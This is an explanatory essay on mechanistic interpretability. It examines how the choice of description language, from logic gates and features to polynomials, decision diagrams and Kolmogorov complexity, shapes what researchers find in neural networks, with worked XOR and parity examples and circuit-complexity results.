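# How the choice of description affects what interpretability finds in a neural network

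## What it means to describe a neural network

A neural network is a computer program that turns numbers into other numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph into a guess at what it shows, or the opening of a sentence into a probability for each possible next word. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the program's rules by adjusting a long list of numbers, the *weights*, until the outputs fit a set of examples. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how the trained network works by finding the steps that lead from input to output. Every such explanation uses a *description language*, meaning a set of parts and rules for combining them, such as logic gates, features or polynomials. The same network may look simple in one language and opaque in another, which raises the question of how much a finding depends on the network and how much on the language.

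Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network consists of millions of weights. Its builders understand the code well enough to teach it. They also have a complete description of the trained network, since they can print every weight and compute every intermediate value, but they still cannot explain how it tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording argue that the builders lack an "intermediate language" between the weights and the behaviour. Their test for such a language is whether a person could use it to write a good image recogniser directly, with no training.

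Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a compact description of this kind exists for complicated tasks. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player can avoid ever losing by following three rules. Nobody knows a similarly short set of rules for Go. Engineers who compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, have trouble getting below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people cannot read the compressed versions either. Lillicrap and Kording attribute this to the many facts about the world that do not follow from one another, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. A system that stores many such facts has to be large.

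Both lengths in their comparison depend on the language of the description. The hundred lines are short partly because a programming library already has names for layers and training steps, and partly because the count leaves out the training images. The argument from balloons is harder to answer this way, because no choice of parts shortens a list of unrelated facts unless the list goes into the language's dictionary, whose length then counts toward the total. So changing the language would probably change only some of a network's apparent complexity.

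Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report a more hopeful result in *Zoom In*. They studied neurons that respond to curves in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and used their account of how these neurons work to set all the weights of a replacement by hand. The replacement behaved much like the original. This meets Lillicrap and Kording's standard, but only for one family of neurons in an early layer.

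### One network written in three ways

A *neuron* takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed function, the *nonlinearity*. The output is the neuron's *activation*. A common nonlinearity is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Neurons that process the same inputs in parallel form a *layer*, and the layers between the network's input and output are called *hidden*.

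The usual teaching example computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. Cinar and Gaussier (2020), in *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)*, take the network from the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, and lecture slides by Kang work it through all four inputs. It has two hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂, and an output y:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
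h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = h₁ − 2h₂

| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A network can be described by a *network circuit*, a subset of its components and connections that, according to its discoverers, produces a given behaviour. Here the circuit has to include the whole network, because removing h₂ changes the outputs to 0, 1, 1, 2, and removing h₁ changes them to 0, 0, 0, −2. In a large network, the interesting claim is that a small subset is enough to produce the behaviour.

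Computer scientists also use "circuit" to mean a *Boolean circuit*, an arrangement of logic gates (such as AND, OR and NOT) that turns input bits into output bits. For example, (x₁ OR x₂) AND NOT (x₁ AND x₂) is a Boolean circuit for XOR with four gates. A Boolean circuit describes a function and needs no neural network, whereas a network circuit is part of a particular trained network and has real-valued weights. Relating the two requires interpreting the network circuit as logic, as Olah and colleagues did when they reported network circuits that implement AND, OR or XOR over visual features.

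That interpretation fits the small network only loosely. Although h₁ is above zero exactly when the OR is true and h₂ exactly when the AND is true, the arithmetic also depends on the size of h₁. When both inputs are on, h₁ is 2, and the weight of −2 on h₂ cancels it. Replacing h₁ by "true" loses the difference between 1 and 2.

**As features.** A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents. Researchers often take it to be a direction in the space of activations, meaning a fixed combination of neurons. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that the literature uses the word for both the property and the internal pattern that carries it, and the two are worth distinguishing. The hidden layer of the XOR network occupies only three points (h₁, h₂) in a plane: (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). We can take the direction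 (1, 0) to carry "exactly one input is on" and (2, 1) to carry "both inputs are on". The output weights (1, −2) give 1 on (1, 0) and 0 on (2, 1). Described this way, the hidden layer already contains the answer, and the output layer only picks it out.

Another pair of features fits the same points exactly. In this pair, (1, 0) represents "at least one input is on" and (1, 1) represents "both inputs are on". When both inputs are on, both features are active and add up to (2, 1), whereas the earlier pair never has more than one active feature. The output is "at least one" minus "both", so this pair shows XOR being built from simpler functions, which the sparser pair does not show.

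An **algebraic description** treats the network as operations on mathematical objects such as polynomials, rotations or groups. Both hidden neurons depend on the inputs only through the sum s = x₁ + x₂. The output is 0, 1 and 0 when s is 0, 1 and 2, so on these inputs the network computes the remainder of s divided by 2. We can also say it computes the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, because h₂ equals x₁x₂ when the inputs are bits. If we recode 0 as +1 and 1 as −1, XOR becomes a single multiplication, which is simpler than four gates if we don't count the recoding as part of the description.

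### Why coordinates matter

Suppose a network has two layers of weights, the matrices W₁ and W₂, with no nonlinearity between them. For an input x the output is W₂W₁x. Now take any invertible matrix R. Then

W₂W₁ = (W₂R⁻¹)(RW₁),

so a network with the weights RW₁ and W₂R⁻¹ gives the same output on every input. Its hidden activations are RW₁x where they used to be W₁x, and each hidden "neuron" may now be a mixture of all the old ones. In such a network, "the seventh neuron detects curves" is a statement about an arbitrary choice of R.

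An elementwise nonlinearity, which acts on each neuron separately, removes most of this freedom. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, asked which changes of coordinates before a nonlinearity σ have an equivalent after it, meaning which invertible matrices A have a partner B such that σ(Ah) = Bσ(h) for every h. Without a nonlinearity, every invertible A qualifies. With ReLU, A can only reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes the same two symmetries in terms of each neuron's weights. We can reorder the neurons together with their weights, or multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by α > 0 and divide its outgoing weights by α, without changing the network's output.

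The XOR network shows what goes wrong otherwise. Setting R = −I flips the sign of everything entering the hidden layer. Without ReLU, flipping the signs of the outgoing weights would undo this. But inputs with one bit on now produce (−1, 0) before ReLU, and the input with both bits on produces (−2, −1). ReLU maps both to (0, 0), so no choice of outgoing weights can produce the different outputs that XOR requires.

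Godfrey and colleagues tested this on trained networks. They took a five-layer image classifier, applied a random matrix to one layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest for 50 epochs (passes through the training data). Matrices that reordered the neurons and rescaled them by positive factors reduced accuracy much less than random rotations did. They also rotated the activations of ResNet-50, a larger image network, and counted how many of the resulting units matched human concepts. The share fell as they rotated further from the individual neurons, but not in two networks that had no nonlinearity at the point of rotation. This suggests that, at least in image networks, there is some reason to treat neurons as natural units where an elementwise nonlinearity acts on them, and little reason to do so elsewhere.

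Most language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a shared vector, the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that no operation singles out the axes of the residual stream, so linear features may lie in any direction there. The axes do have a special status inside the blocks where an elementwise nonlinearity acts.

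A neuron's special status does not guarantee that it has a single clear meaning. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Separately trained networks also usually differ by more than the order of their neurons. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one network to the late layers of another. A connecting layer that could only reorder and rescale neurons lost less than about 10% accuracy at most positions, but an unrestricted linear layer did better.

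### Overlapping features, and how researchers test a description

The usual explanation for neurons like the one that responds to cats and cars is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using directions that overlap. For example, three directions fit in a plane at 120° to each other. If only one feature is active at a time, its projection onto each of the other two directions is negative, so a ReLU sets it to zero. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons with several meanings can also arise when there are enough neurons for every feature.

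A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network meant to undo superposition. It is trained to rewrite each activation vector h as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned list, typically by minimising ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the columns of D are the directions, z gives the amount of each direction, and λ sets the penalty for using more. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the learned list is not the only possible one.

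*Faithfulness* is how closely a description reproduces what the network does. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple measure for circuits, the share of inputs on which the circuit's output differs from the full network's. The XOR network without h₂ is wrong on one of four inputs, so its error is 1/4.

An algorithm can match a network's outputs without matching its intermediate steps. To test those steps, researchers use an *interchange intervention*, in which they replace part of the network's internal state with the state it has on another input and check whether the output changes as it would under the proposed algorithm. This requires an *alignment map*, a function that translates the network's internal states into the algorithm's variables. If interventions on the network always have the same effect as the corresponding interventions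 on the algorithm, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network.

The XOR network shows how much the result of a test can depend on the map. If the network runs on (1, 1) but h₁ is given the value it has on (0, 1), the output is 1 − 2 = −1. The corresponding swap in the Boolean circuit leaves the OR true, so the predicted output is "false". If the map treats everything below ½ as false, −1 matches that prediction, and the Boolean circuit also passes every other swap of hidden-neuron values. If the map accepts only 0 and 1 as outputs, three of the six possible combinations of h₁ and h₂ fail.

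### Three questions that evidence can answer

There is no agreed standard for settling such cases. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that the field does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) divides the quality of an explanation into faithfulness and complexity. This is a useful start, but the measure of complexity itself depends on the language chosen for the description. Whether findings depend on the choice of description is too broad a question to answer at once, but it can be split into three narrower ones.

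The apparent complexity of a mechanism can change with the description. A mechanism that involves few parts in one coordinate system can look spread out in another, and *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) holds that the choice of coordinates defines what the mechanism's units are. For XOR, the change is from four gates to one multiplication, which hardly matters. The more important questions are how large the gap can get and whether it is large for networks that people actually train.

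Méloux and colleagues call an explanation *identifiable*, a term from statistics, when it is the only one that meets the stated criteria. In their small networks trained on XOR, many rival explanations met the criteria. Williams and colleagues doubt that uniqueness was ever a reasonable goal. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the true level, and the best way to divide up a network may likewise depend on whether one wants to control it or predict how it generalises. This is a good objection to some complaints about non-uniqueness, but Méloux and colleagues had largely allowed for it. They count two explanations as rivals only when both have the same goal and simplify in the same way, yet propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The two pairs of features for XOR, by contrast, are nearly translations of each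 other, since "exactly one" is "at least one" minus "both".

Different descriptions of a network can lead to different predictions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes prediction on new examples and testability by intervention in its definition of a mechanistic explanation. The descriptions of the XOR network all agree on the four inputs in the table, but they differ on others. For the input (½, ½), the network outputs 1, the polynomial gives ½, and the Boolean circuit gives no output. For (3, 0), the network outputs −1, the polynomial gives 3, and the remainder rule gives 1. If two descriptions agreed on every input and every intervention, choosing between them would be a matter of convenience, like choosing between miles and kilometres. Where they disagree, an experiment can decide between them. Hu and colleagues therefore advise researchers to treat the choice of neurons,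 features or network circuits as a separate hypothesis and to check it against evidence from neighbouring levels.

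## Proofs that the size of a description depends on its language

For XOR on two bits, changing the language saved a few gates at most. With more bits the savings can be very large, and for some functions mathematicians have proved how large. The usual example is *parity*, which extends XOR to n bits and is 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The proofs are about functions rather than trained networks, so they set a minimum size for any description, in a given language, of what a network computes, regardless of how the network computes it.

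### The parity of four bits

Suppose we write the parity of four bits in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which is a list of rules joined by OR, where each rule is an AND of conditions such as "x₁ is 1" or "x₂ is 0". Every rule must mention all four bits, because flipping a missing bit would change the parity while the rule still applied. Each rule therefore covers a single input, and we need one for every input with an odd number of 1s. Four inputs contain one 1 and four contain three, so we need 8 rules. For n bits, we need 2ⁿ⁻¹.

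If the language has an XOR gate, three gates are enough to compute the parity of four bits: ((x₁ XOR x₂) XOR x₃) XOR x₄. For n bits, it takes n − 1 gates. A language without XOR can build each XOR gate from four AND, OR and NOT gates, for a total of 12 gates for four bits, or 4(n − 1) for n bits. The list of rules is long mainly because the format doesn't allow intermediate results, so every rule has to be written in terms of the original bits.

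As an ordinary polynomial in variables that are 0 or 1, the parity of four bits is

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)
− 2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ + x₂x₄ + x₃x₄)
+ 4(x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₄ + x₁x₃x₄ + x₂x₃x₄)
− 8x₁x₂x₃x₄.

The polynomial for the parity of four bits has 4 + 6 + 4 + 1 = 15 terms, and the one for n bits has 2ⁿ − 1. If all four bits are 1, the four-bit polynomial gives 4 − 12 + 16 − 8 = 0. Neither can be written with fewer terms, because each function of bits has only one polynomial without powers such as x₁² (these are unnecessary, since x₁² equals x₁).

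The +1/−1 recoding that turned XOR into one multiplication works for any number of bits. With z = 1 − 2x for each bit, the parity of four bits is the product z₁z₂z₃z₄. Multiplying out (1 − 2x₁)(1 − 2x₂)(1 − 2x₃)(1 − 2x₄) gives 16 terms, and converting the output back to 0 and 1 removes the constant, which leaves the 15 terms. Chattopadhyay, Dahiya and Lovett (2025), in *Exact versus Approximate Representations of Boolean Functions in the De Morgan Basis*, give the number of terms for n bits as 2ⁿ, which includes the constant.

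### A function that reverses the ranking

The AND of four bits is one rule in DNF and one term, x₁x₂x₃x₄, in the 0/1 polynomial. In the +1/−1 coding it is

(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)(1 − z₄) / 16,

which multiplies out to 16 terms, or 2ⁿ for n bits.

| Language | Parity, n bits | n = 4 | AND, n bits | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR of ANDs (DNF) | 2ⁿ⁻¹ rules | 8 | 1 rule | 1 |
| XOR gates only | n − 1 gates | 3 | impossible | – |
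| Polynomial, bits as 0/1 | 2ⁿ − 1 terms | 15 | 1 term | 1 |
| Polynomial, bits as +1/−1 | 1 term | 1 | 2ⁿ terms | 16 |

Even renaming the variables can change the size of a description. Chattopadhyay and colleagues point out that the OR of n bits has 2ⁿ − 1 terms as a polynomial in 0/1 variables x, but only two if we use variables y = 1 − x, which are 1 when the bit is off. For four bits, the two-term polynomial is 1 − y₁y₂y₃y₄.

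Counting the recoding towards the length, as should have been done for two-bit XOR, adds only one small step per bit, while the recoding saves nearly 2ⁿ terms. However, much of the gap in the table comes from rules about format. Four-bit parity already has a short expression in 0/1 variables, (1 − (1 − 2x₁)(1 − 2x₂)(1 − 2x₃)(1 − 2x₄))/2, which becomes long only if the language requires us to multiply out the brackets. A language that permits brackets has short expressions for both parity and AND.

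Even a more permissive language can give short descriptions to only a few functions, and the choice of language determines which ones, because there are far more functions than short descriptions. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 functions from four bits to one bit, but only 32,767 strings shorter than 15 bits, so in any language more than half of these functions need descriptions of at least 15 bits. Shannon proved the equivalent result for Boolean circuits in 1949: almost every function of n bits needs about 2ⁿ/n two-input gates (Xu, 2021, *Separating Circuits*).

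Networks usually only approximate a function, and allowing approximation narrows some of the gaps. Chattopadhyay and colleagues consider polynomials that come within 1/3 of the right value on every input. In the +1/−1 coding, this reduces the number of terms for AND from 2ⁿ to the order of n². In the 0/1 coding, they prove that approximation can help much less. If an exact polynomial needs s terms and an approximate one needs t, then log s is at most on the order of (log t)² · log n. For parity, even an approximate polynomial in the 0/1 coding therefore needs at least about 2 to the power √(n/log n) terms, up to a constant factor in the exponent.

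### How many layers, and which gates

Circuits can be built from NOT gates and from AND and OR gates that accept any number of inputs. A list of rules is such a circuit with two layers, not counting the NOTs on the inputs. To compute the parity of 100 bits, the list needs 2⁹⁹ rules, about 6 × 10²⁹. A three-layer circuit can compute the parity of ten groups of ten bits and combine the results, using 10,753 gates. With no limit on depth, the chain of XORs takes 396 gates.

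Håstad proved that at any fixed depth, the number of gates needed to compute the parity of n bits still grows faster than every power of n. A circuit with d layers needs at least exp(c · n^(1/(d−1))) gates, where c depends on d. According to Xu, about n · 2^(n^(1/(d−1))) gates are enough, so Håstad's lower bound is close to the true minimum.

The proof sets most of the input bits to random values. Parity then becomes parity, or its negation, on the bits that remain free, while a small circuit becomes much simpler. Suppose that each AND in one of the bottom ORs has at most k inputs, and that we leave each bit free with probability p. Håstad's *switching lemma* bounds the chance that computing this OR of ANDs still requires reading s or more free bits, one after another. In the version that Xu proves, the chance is at most (5pk)ˢ. With k = 4 and p = 1/40, it is below one in a thousand for s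 = 10. If reading a few bits is always enough to compute the function, it can also be written as an AND of short ORs. Rewriting it this way puts two layers of the same gate next to each other, so they merge and the circuit loses a layer. After enough rounds, only a list of rules remains, and the rules are too short to mention every free bit, as parity requires.

*Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (Wesonga, 2026) gives a computer-checked version of this proof with explicit constants. For three layers, its formula guarantees more than a single gate only once the input has about 33 million bits, so an exponential lower bound of this kind may be small for a circuit or network of ordinary size. However, Wesonga does not claim that the constants are the best possible, and the two-layer count of 2ⁿ⁻¹ is exact at every size.

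The bound also depends on the gates. A *threshold gate* adds up its inputs, possibly with weights, and outputs 1 if the total passes a cutoff, much as a neuron does. For four bits, let tₖ be a threshold gate that outputs 1 when at least k of the bits are 1. Then t₁ − t₂ + t₃ − t₄ is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 as the number of 1s goes from zero to four, and one more threshold gate can compute this sum and output the parity. In general, n + 1 threshold gates in two layers compute the parity of n bits exactly. The ReLU network for XOR extends to four bits in the same way. If hₖ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − k + 1), then h₁ − 2h₂ + 2h₃ − 2h₄ is their parity.

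A network with 100 hidden neurons can thus compute a function that takes 2⁹⁹ rules to write down. A researcher who translated the network into rules would conclude that it was too complicated to understand, even though its weights follow an obvious pattern. The network can be this small only if both layers can count their active inputs. *Polynomials that Sign Represent Parity and Descartes' Rule of Signs* proves that if the lower layer consists of AND gates and only the top gate is a threshold gate, computing the parity of n bits takes at least (3/2)ⁿ gates, or about 4 × 10¹⁷ for 100 bits.

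Allowing a few errors makes the threshold network smaller still. *Super-Linear Gate and Super-Quadratic Wire Lower Bounds* (2015) gives a two-layer threshold circuit with on the order of √n gates that computes parity correctly on most inputs. This works because most inputs have close to n/2 ones. For example, more than 99% of 100-bit inputs have between 37 and 63 ones, and 26 gates in the first layer can tell those counts apart.

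Håstad's bound applies to some neural networks, even though neurons resemble threshold gates. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, show that whether it applies depends on how precisely the network calculates. They study transformers with a fixed number of layers whose input includes extra filler symbols, or *pause tokens*. If each number inside the network has a fixed number of bits, these transformers compute exactly the functions that have AND/OR/NOT circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, so by Håstad's bound none of them computes parity at every input length. If the precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, they can compute everything that constant-depth threshold circuits of polynomial size can, including parity. At that precision, the network's numbers can hold a count up to the input length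 n, which takes about log₂ n bits.

### Short descriptions and useful ones

Length is only one reason to prefer a language. In *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, Darwiche and Marquis (2011, first published 2002) compare more than a dozen languages for Boolean functions by length and by the questions that each makes quick to answer. They call language A at least as *succinct* as language B if every description in B has an equivalent in A that is at most polynomially longer. This definition ignores the difference between n gates and n³ gates, and it doesn't require a fast way to find the equivalent description.

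Their languages are all networks of AND and OR gates, with NOT applied only to the inputs. Extra conditions on the format make some questions fast to answer, meaning in time polynomial in the length of the description. The table starts with the most succinct language and adds a condition with each row until the last, which is a list.

| Language | Condition | Questions that become fast |
|---|---|---|
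| DNNF | Branches of an AND share no bits | Can the output ever be 1? Which inputs make it 1? |
| d-DNNF | No two branches of an OR are true together | Is the output always 1? How many inputs make it 1? |
| FBDD | Each OR tests one bit | None known |
| OBDD | Every path tests the bits in the same order | Are two descriptions equivalent? |
| OBDD with a fixed order | All descriptions use one chosen order | Does one description imply another? |
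| MODS | A full list of the inputs that give 1 | None beyond those above |

The result that DNNF is more succinct than d-DNNF depends on an unproved but widely believed assumption in complexity theory. Most steps down the table lead to a less succinct language that answers more questions quickly. DNF is one exception, since it is less succinct than DNNF, yet Darwiche and Marquis find no additional question that it makes fast. They treat readability as a separate matter and note that the most powerful languages they compare are unsuitable for people to read or write. They advise deciding which questions matter and then choosing the most succinct language that answers them quickly.

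An *ordered binary decision diagram*, or OBDD, is a flow chart that tests one bit at a time and ends at 0 or 1. Different paths can merge, which keeps the diagram small for parity. After each test, the diagram only has to track whether the number of 1s so far is odd, so four bits need one test of x₁ and two of each later bit, seven in total. Darwiche and Marquis use parity to show that OBDDs can be exponentially shorter than DNF. They also cite a function about groups of connected points in a graph for which DNF is short and decision diagrams are exponentially long, so neither language is at least as succinct as the other.

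The order of the tests can matter just as much. A diagram that checks whether ten pairs of bits match (x₁ = y₁, x₂ = y₂ and so on) needs 30 tests if it tests each x just before its partner y, but more than 3,000 if it tests all the x's first. In the second case, each combination of x values has to lead to a different node.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) make a similar comparison between machine-learning models in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. Counting how many ways of filling in missing input bits lead to a "yes" is fast for FBDDs, a type of decision diagram, but intractable for a perceptron (a single threshold neuron) under standard assumptions. Finding the smallest set of input bits that settles a decision is fast for the perceptron but NP-complete for FBDDs. Both problems are hard for multilayer ReLU networks. These results don't support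 a single scale of interpretability, even for very simple models, because the ranking depends on which question is asked.

### Why multiplication has no small decision diagram

Multiplication also has a simple arithmetic rule, but unlike parity, it has no short OBDD. Qin (2026) traces the history of this result in *Upper and lower bounds on the OBDD-width of a special integer multiplication*. In 1986 Bryant proved that for every order of the tests, some bit of the product of two n-bit numbers needs at least 2^(n/8) nodes. In 1991 he proved the same bound for the middle bit. Woelfel raised the middle-bit bound to 2^(n/2)/61 in 2005. For 64-bit numbers, this increases the lower bound from 256 nodes to about 70 million.

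Lower bounds like these come from counting the nodes a diagram needs after it has tested some of the bits. If two settings of those bits would give different answers for some setting of the remaining bits, their paths must have reached different nodes, since paths that reach the same node give the same answer from there. The diagram therefore needs at least as many nodes as there are partial inputs that all differ from one another in this way. Parity has two kinds of partial input, odd and even, while multiplication has exponentially many, because the middle bit of the product depends on carries from many combinations of earlier bits.

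Multiplication has short descriptions in other languages. Schoolbook long multiplication of n-bit numbers gives a Boolean circuit with on the order of n² gates, and in arithmetic, multiplication is a single operation, x × y. If a network multiplied its inputs and a researcher could describe it only with OBDDs, the diagram would be enormous because of the limits of OBDDs.

Qin notes that each function has exactly one OBDD once the order of tests is fixed and all redundant nodes are removed. Multiplied-out polynomials are also unique. This uniqueness is an advantage for making explanations identifiable. Méloux and colleagues found many rival explanations for small XOR networks, and a stricter language could reduce such a list to one. But the uniqueness comes from the rules of the language, and a different order of tests would give a different unique diagram. It also applies only to the function,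 whereas Méloux and colleagues wanted to know which steps the network uses to compute it.

### Languages that can imitate each other

None of the formats so far has loops. In a general programming language, which does have them, one short program can compute parity for any number of bits by counting the 1s and returning the remainder after division by 2. This suggests measuring an object, such as a file with all the weights of a network, by the length of the shortest program that produces it, called its *Kolmogorov complexity*. We write K_U(x) for the number of bits in the shortest program that produces x in the language U.

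This number still depends on U, but the *invariance theorem* limits how much. For any two suitable universal languages U and V, there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x.

*Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) credits the theorem to Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin, who found it independently in the 1960s. The proof puts an interpreter for V, written in U, in front of any V program, which makes a U program with the same output. This adds only the length of the interpreter, however long the V program is. An interpreter for U written in V gives the other half of the bound. The word "suitable" excludes languages that stretch programs. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of a universal machine that takes its program as a row of 1s, which can make a program exponentially longer.

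The theorem is consistent with the results on parity because DNF isn't universal. We can write an interpreter for DNF in Python, but not one for Python in DNF. The shortest description in a universal language is therefore at most a constant longer than the shortest one in a restricted language, but the restricted language's can be longer by any amount.

For a single finite object, however, the constant can be larger than the description itself. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how any universal language can be changed so that one very short program outputs a chosen long string. The new language is still universal and the theorem still holds, but the constant now includes the length of the string. The same change would give any chosen network a very short description. Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits rather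 than tens of thousands, but this was a supposition, and even hundreds of bits can be more than the whole description of a small network. For this reason, *LT^2C^2* (2013), which deals with short sequences, treats the choice of machine as a fundamental problem.

Suppose c is 500 bits and two candidate algorithms for a network have shortest programs of 300 and 700 bits. In the other language, the first could need as many as 800 bits and the second as few as 200, so the theorem doesn't determine which is simpler. The order could not reverse if the two lengths differed by more than 2c, or 1,000 bits. The theorem also guarantees that c stays the same as objects grow. A universal language can be designed to give one truth table a short program, but it can't give short programs to every member of an infinite series of truth tables whose shortest programs keep growing in another universal language.

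A constant difference in description length matters less for whole models than for explanations of their parts. A language model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 128 billion bits, so a constant of a few thousand bits hardly affects the total. But the same constant could easily change which of two accounts of a single behaviour is shorter, if each is only a few hundred bits long.

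## What hardness results for Boolean circuits imply for trained networks

Håstad's bound applies to circuits with a fixed number of layers. Mathematicians know far less about Boolean circuits of unlimited depth, and one argument that interpretability cannot work in general starts from that fact.

Engineers can often round a trained network's weights to fewer bits with little loss in performance. This suggests that the trained network is in effect a Boolean circuit, and that continuous values matter only during training, which works by making small adjustments. But researchers have struggled for decades to understand general Boolean circuits. Shannon's counting argument shows that almost every function needs an enormous circuit, yet nobody has proved that any problem whose solutions are quick to check needs more gates than a fixed multiple of the input length. If people are this bad at reasoning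 about circuits, the argument goes, they will probably fail to read whatever circuits training produces.

This conclusion concerns a general method for reading networks. A researcher could still study one network and learn a useful algorithm from it. That algorithm could be simple even if the circuit is large, because circuits have no loops and need separate gates for every step a program runs.

One reply is that understanding general circuits may be extremely hard but not impossible. Another is that interpretability doesn't have to deal with every possible circuit. Networks trained on similar data may arrive at similar algorithms built from recurring parts, much as evolution reuses the same structures in different animals. Both replies are reasonable, but neither addresses the problems in the individual steps of the argument.

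### Translating networks into gates

A network that calculates with a fixed number of bits computes a function from bits to bits, so some Boolean circuit computes the same function. A method for understanding all Boolean circuits would therefore also work for networks. But to conclude that trained networks are hard to understand, we would need to show that they include the circuits that are hard to understand. A problem that is hard in general can be easy in particular cases. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually stops, but it is easy to prove that a particular sorting program does.

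Conversely, any Boolean circuit can be rewritten as a ReLU network of about the same size. If x and y are bits, then x AND y is ReLU(x + y − 1), NOT x is 1 − x, and x OR y is 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y). Hardness results for circuits carry over to networks through this translation. But the weights of such a network come from the translation, and training might never produce them.

Translating a network into gates also hides structure. A neuron with 1,000 inputs can be written in one line of algebra, ReLU(w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀ + b). If the weights and inputs are 8-bit integers, schoolbook multiplication of one weight by one input takes 320 gates, made up of 64 AND gates, 48 full adders of 5 gates each and 8 half adders of 2 gates each. The neuron's 1,000 multiplications therefore take 320,000 gates, and adding the products takes roughly another 80,000. Many of these gates become redundant once training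 has fixed the weights, but more than 100,000 would probably remain.

Most of this bulk is repetition, and the description would be much shorter in a language that lets us define a multiplier once and reuse it. However, a researcher who had only the list of gates would first have to discover that it contained multipliers, which is obvious from the original weights. The line of algebra has limits too, since it doesn't explain why the 1,000 weights have the values they do.

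The example also shows that low precision doesn't make a neuron behave like a logic gate. The sum of 1,000 products of 8-bit numbers can be 26 bits long, so the neuron can still add up many pieces of weak evidence. London and Kanade's results on transformers showed that whether a network can hold a count of its inputs affects which functions it can compute.

### Lower bounds are about every possible circuit

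To prove that a task needs at least a certain number of gates, a mathematician has to show that every smaller circuit, including those that work in ways nobody has thought of, gets some input wrong. An interpretability researcher has one network, and can run it on any input and change any part of it. For example, we can explain every gate in the schoolbook circuit for multiplication, but nobody knows the size of the smallest circuit that multiplies.

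The lack of lower bounds is still weak evidence for pessimism. Lower bounds may be lacking because many tasks have small circuits of an unfamiliar kind, which training might find. Kolmogorov conjectured that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes on the order of n² steps, but in 1960 Karatsuba found a method that takes about n^1.585. An unfamiliar algorithm can be hard to find but easy to understand, as Karatsuba's is, since it mainly replaces four multiplications of half-length numbers with three.

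### Hard questions about a given network

Complexity theory also has results about circuits we already have, and these give better grounds for pessimism. The best-known problem is deciding whether any input makes a given Boolean circuit output 1. This problem is in *NP*, the class of problems for which a "yes" answer has a short certificate that is quick to check, in this case an input that gives 1. It is also *NP-complete*, meaning it is among the hardest problems in NP. No known algorithm solves an NP-complete problem in polynomial time in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

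Barceló and colleagues prove similar results for neural networks that take bits as inputs. Their networks have rational weights, ReLU in the hidden layers, and a step function at the output, which gives 1 if its input is at least zero and 0 otherwise. One question is whether flipping at most k input bits can change the network's decision. This is easy to answer for a single neuron, because we can flip the k bits that push its total furthest towards the other decision. The question becomes NP-complete for networks with hidden layers.

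The proof uses *vertex cover*, the problem of choosing as few points in a graph as possible so that every line has at least one chosen end. To encode this problem in a network, let xᵢ be 1 if we choose point i and 0 otherwise. For each line between points i and j, the network has a hidden neuron ReLU(1 − xᵢ − xⱼ), which is 1 if neither end is chosen and 0 otherwise. The output is a step function applied to minus the sum of the hidden neurons, so it is 1 only when every line has a chosen end. If all the bits start at 0, the smallest number of flips that changes the output is the size of the smallest vertex cover.

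We know exactly how this network works, and its description fits in a paragraph. We still can't quickly answer every question about its behaviour, just as someone can know all the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win. Hardness results of this kind therefore show that a short, accurate description of a network may not be enough to answer the questions we care about, not that no such description exists. Barceló and colleagues claim only that their measure of interpretability can be compared with common opinions, such as that neural networks are harder to interpret than decision trees. They don't claim it is the right definition.

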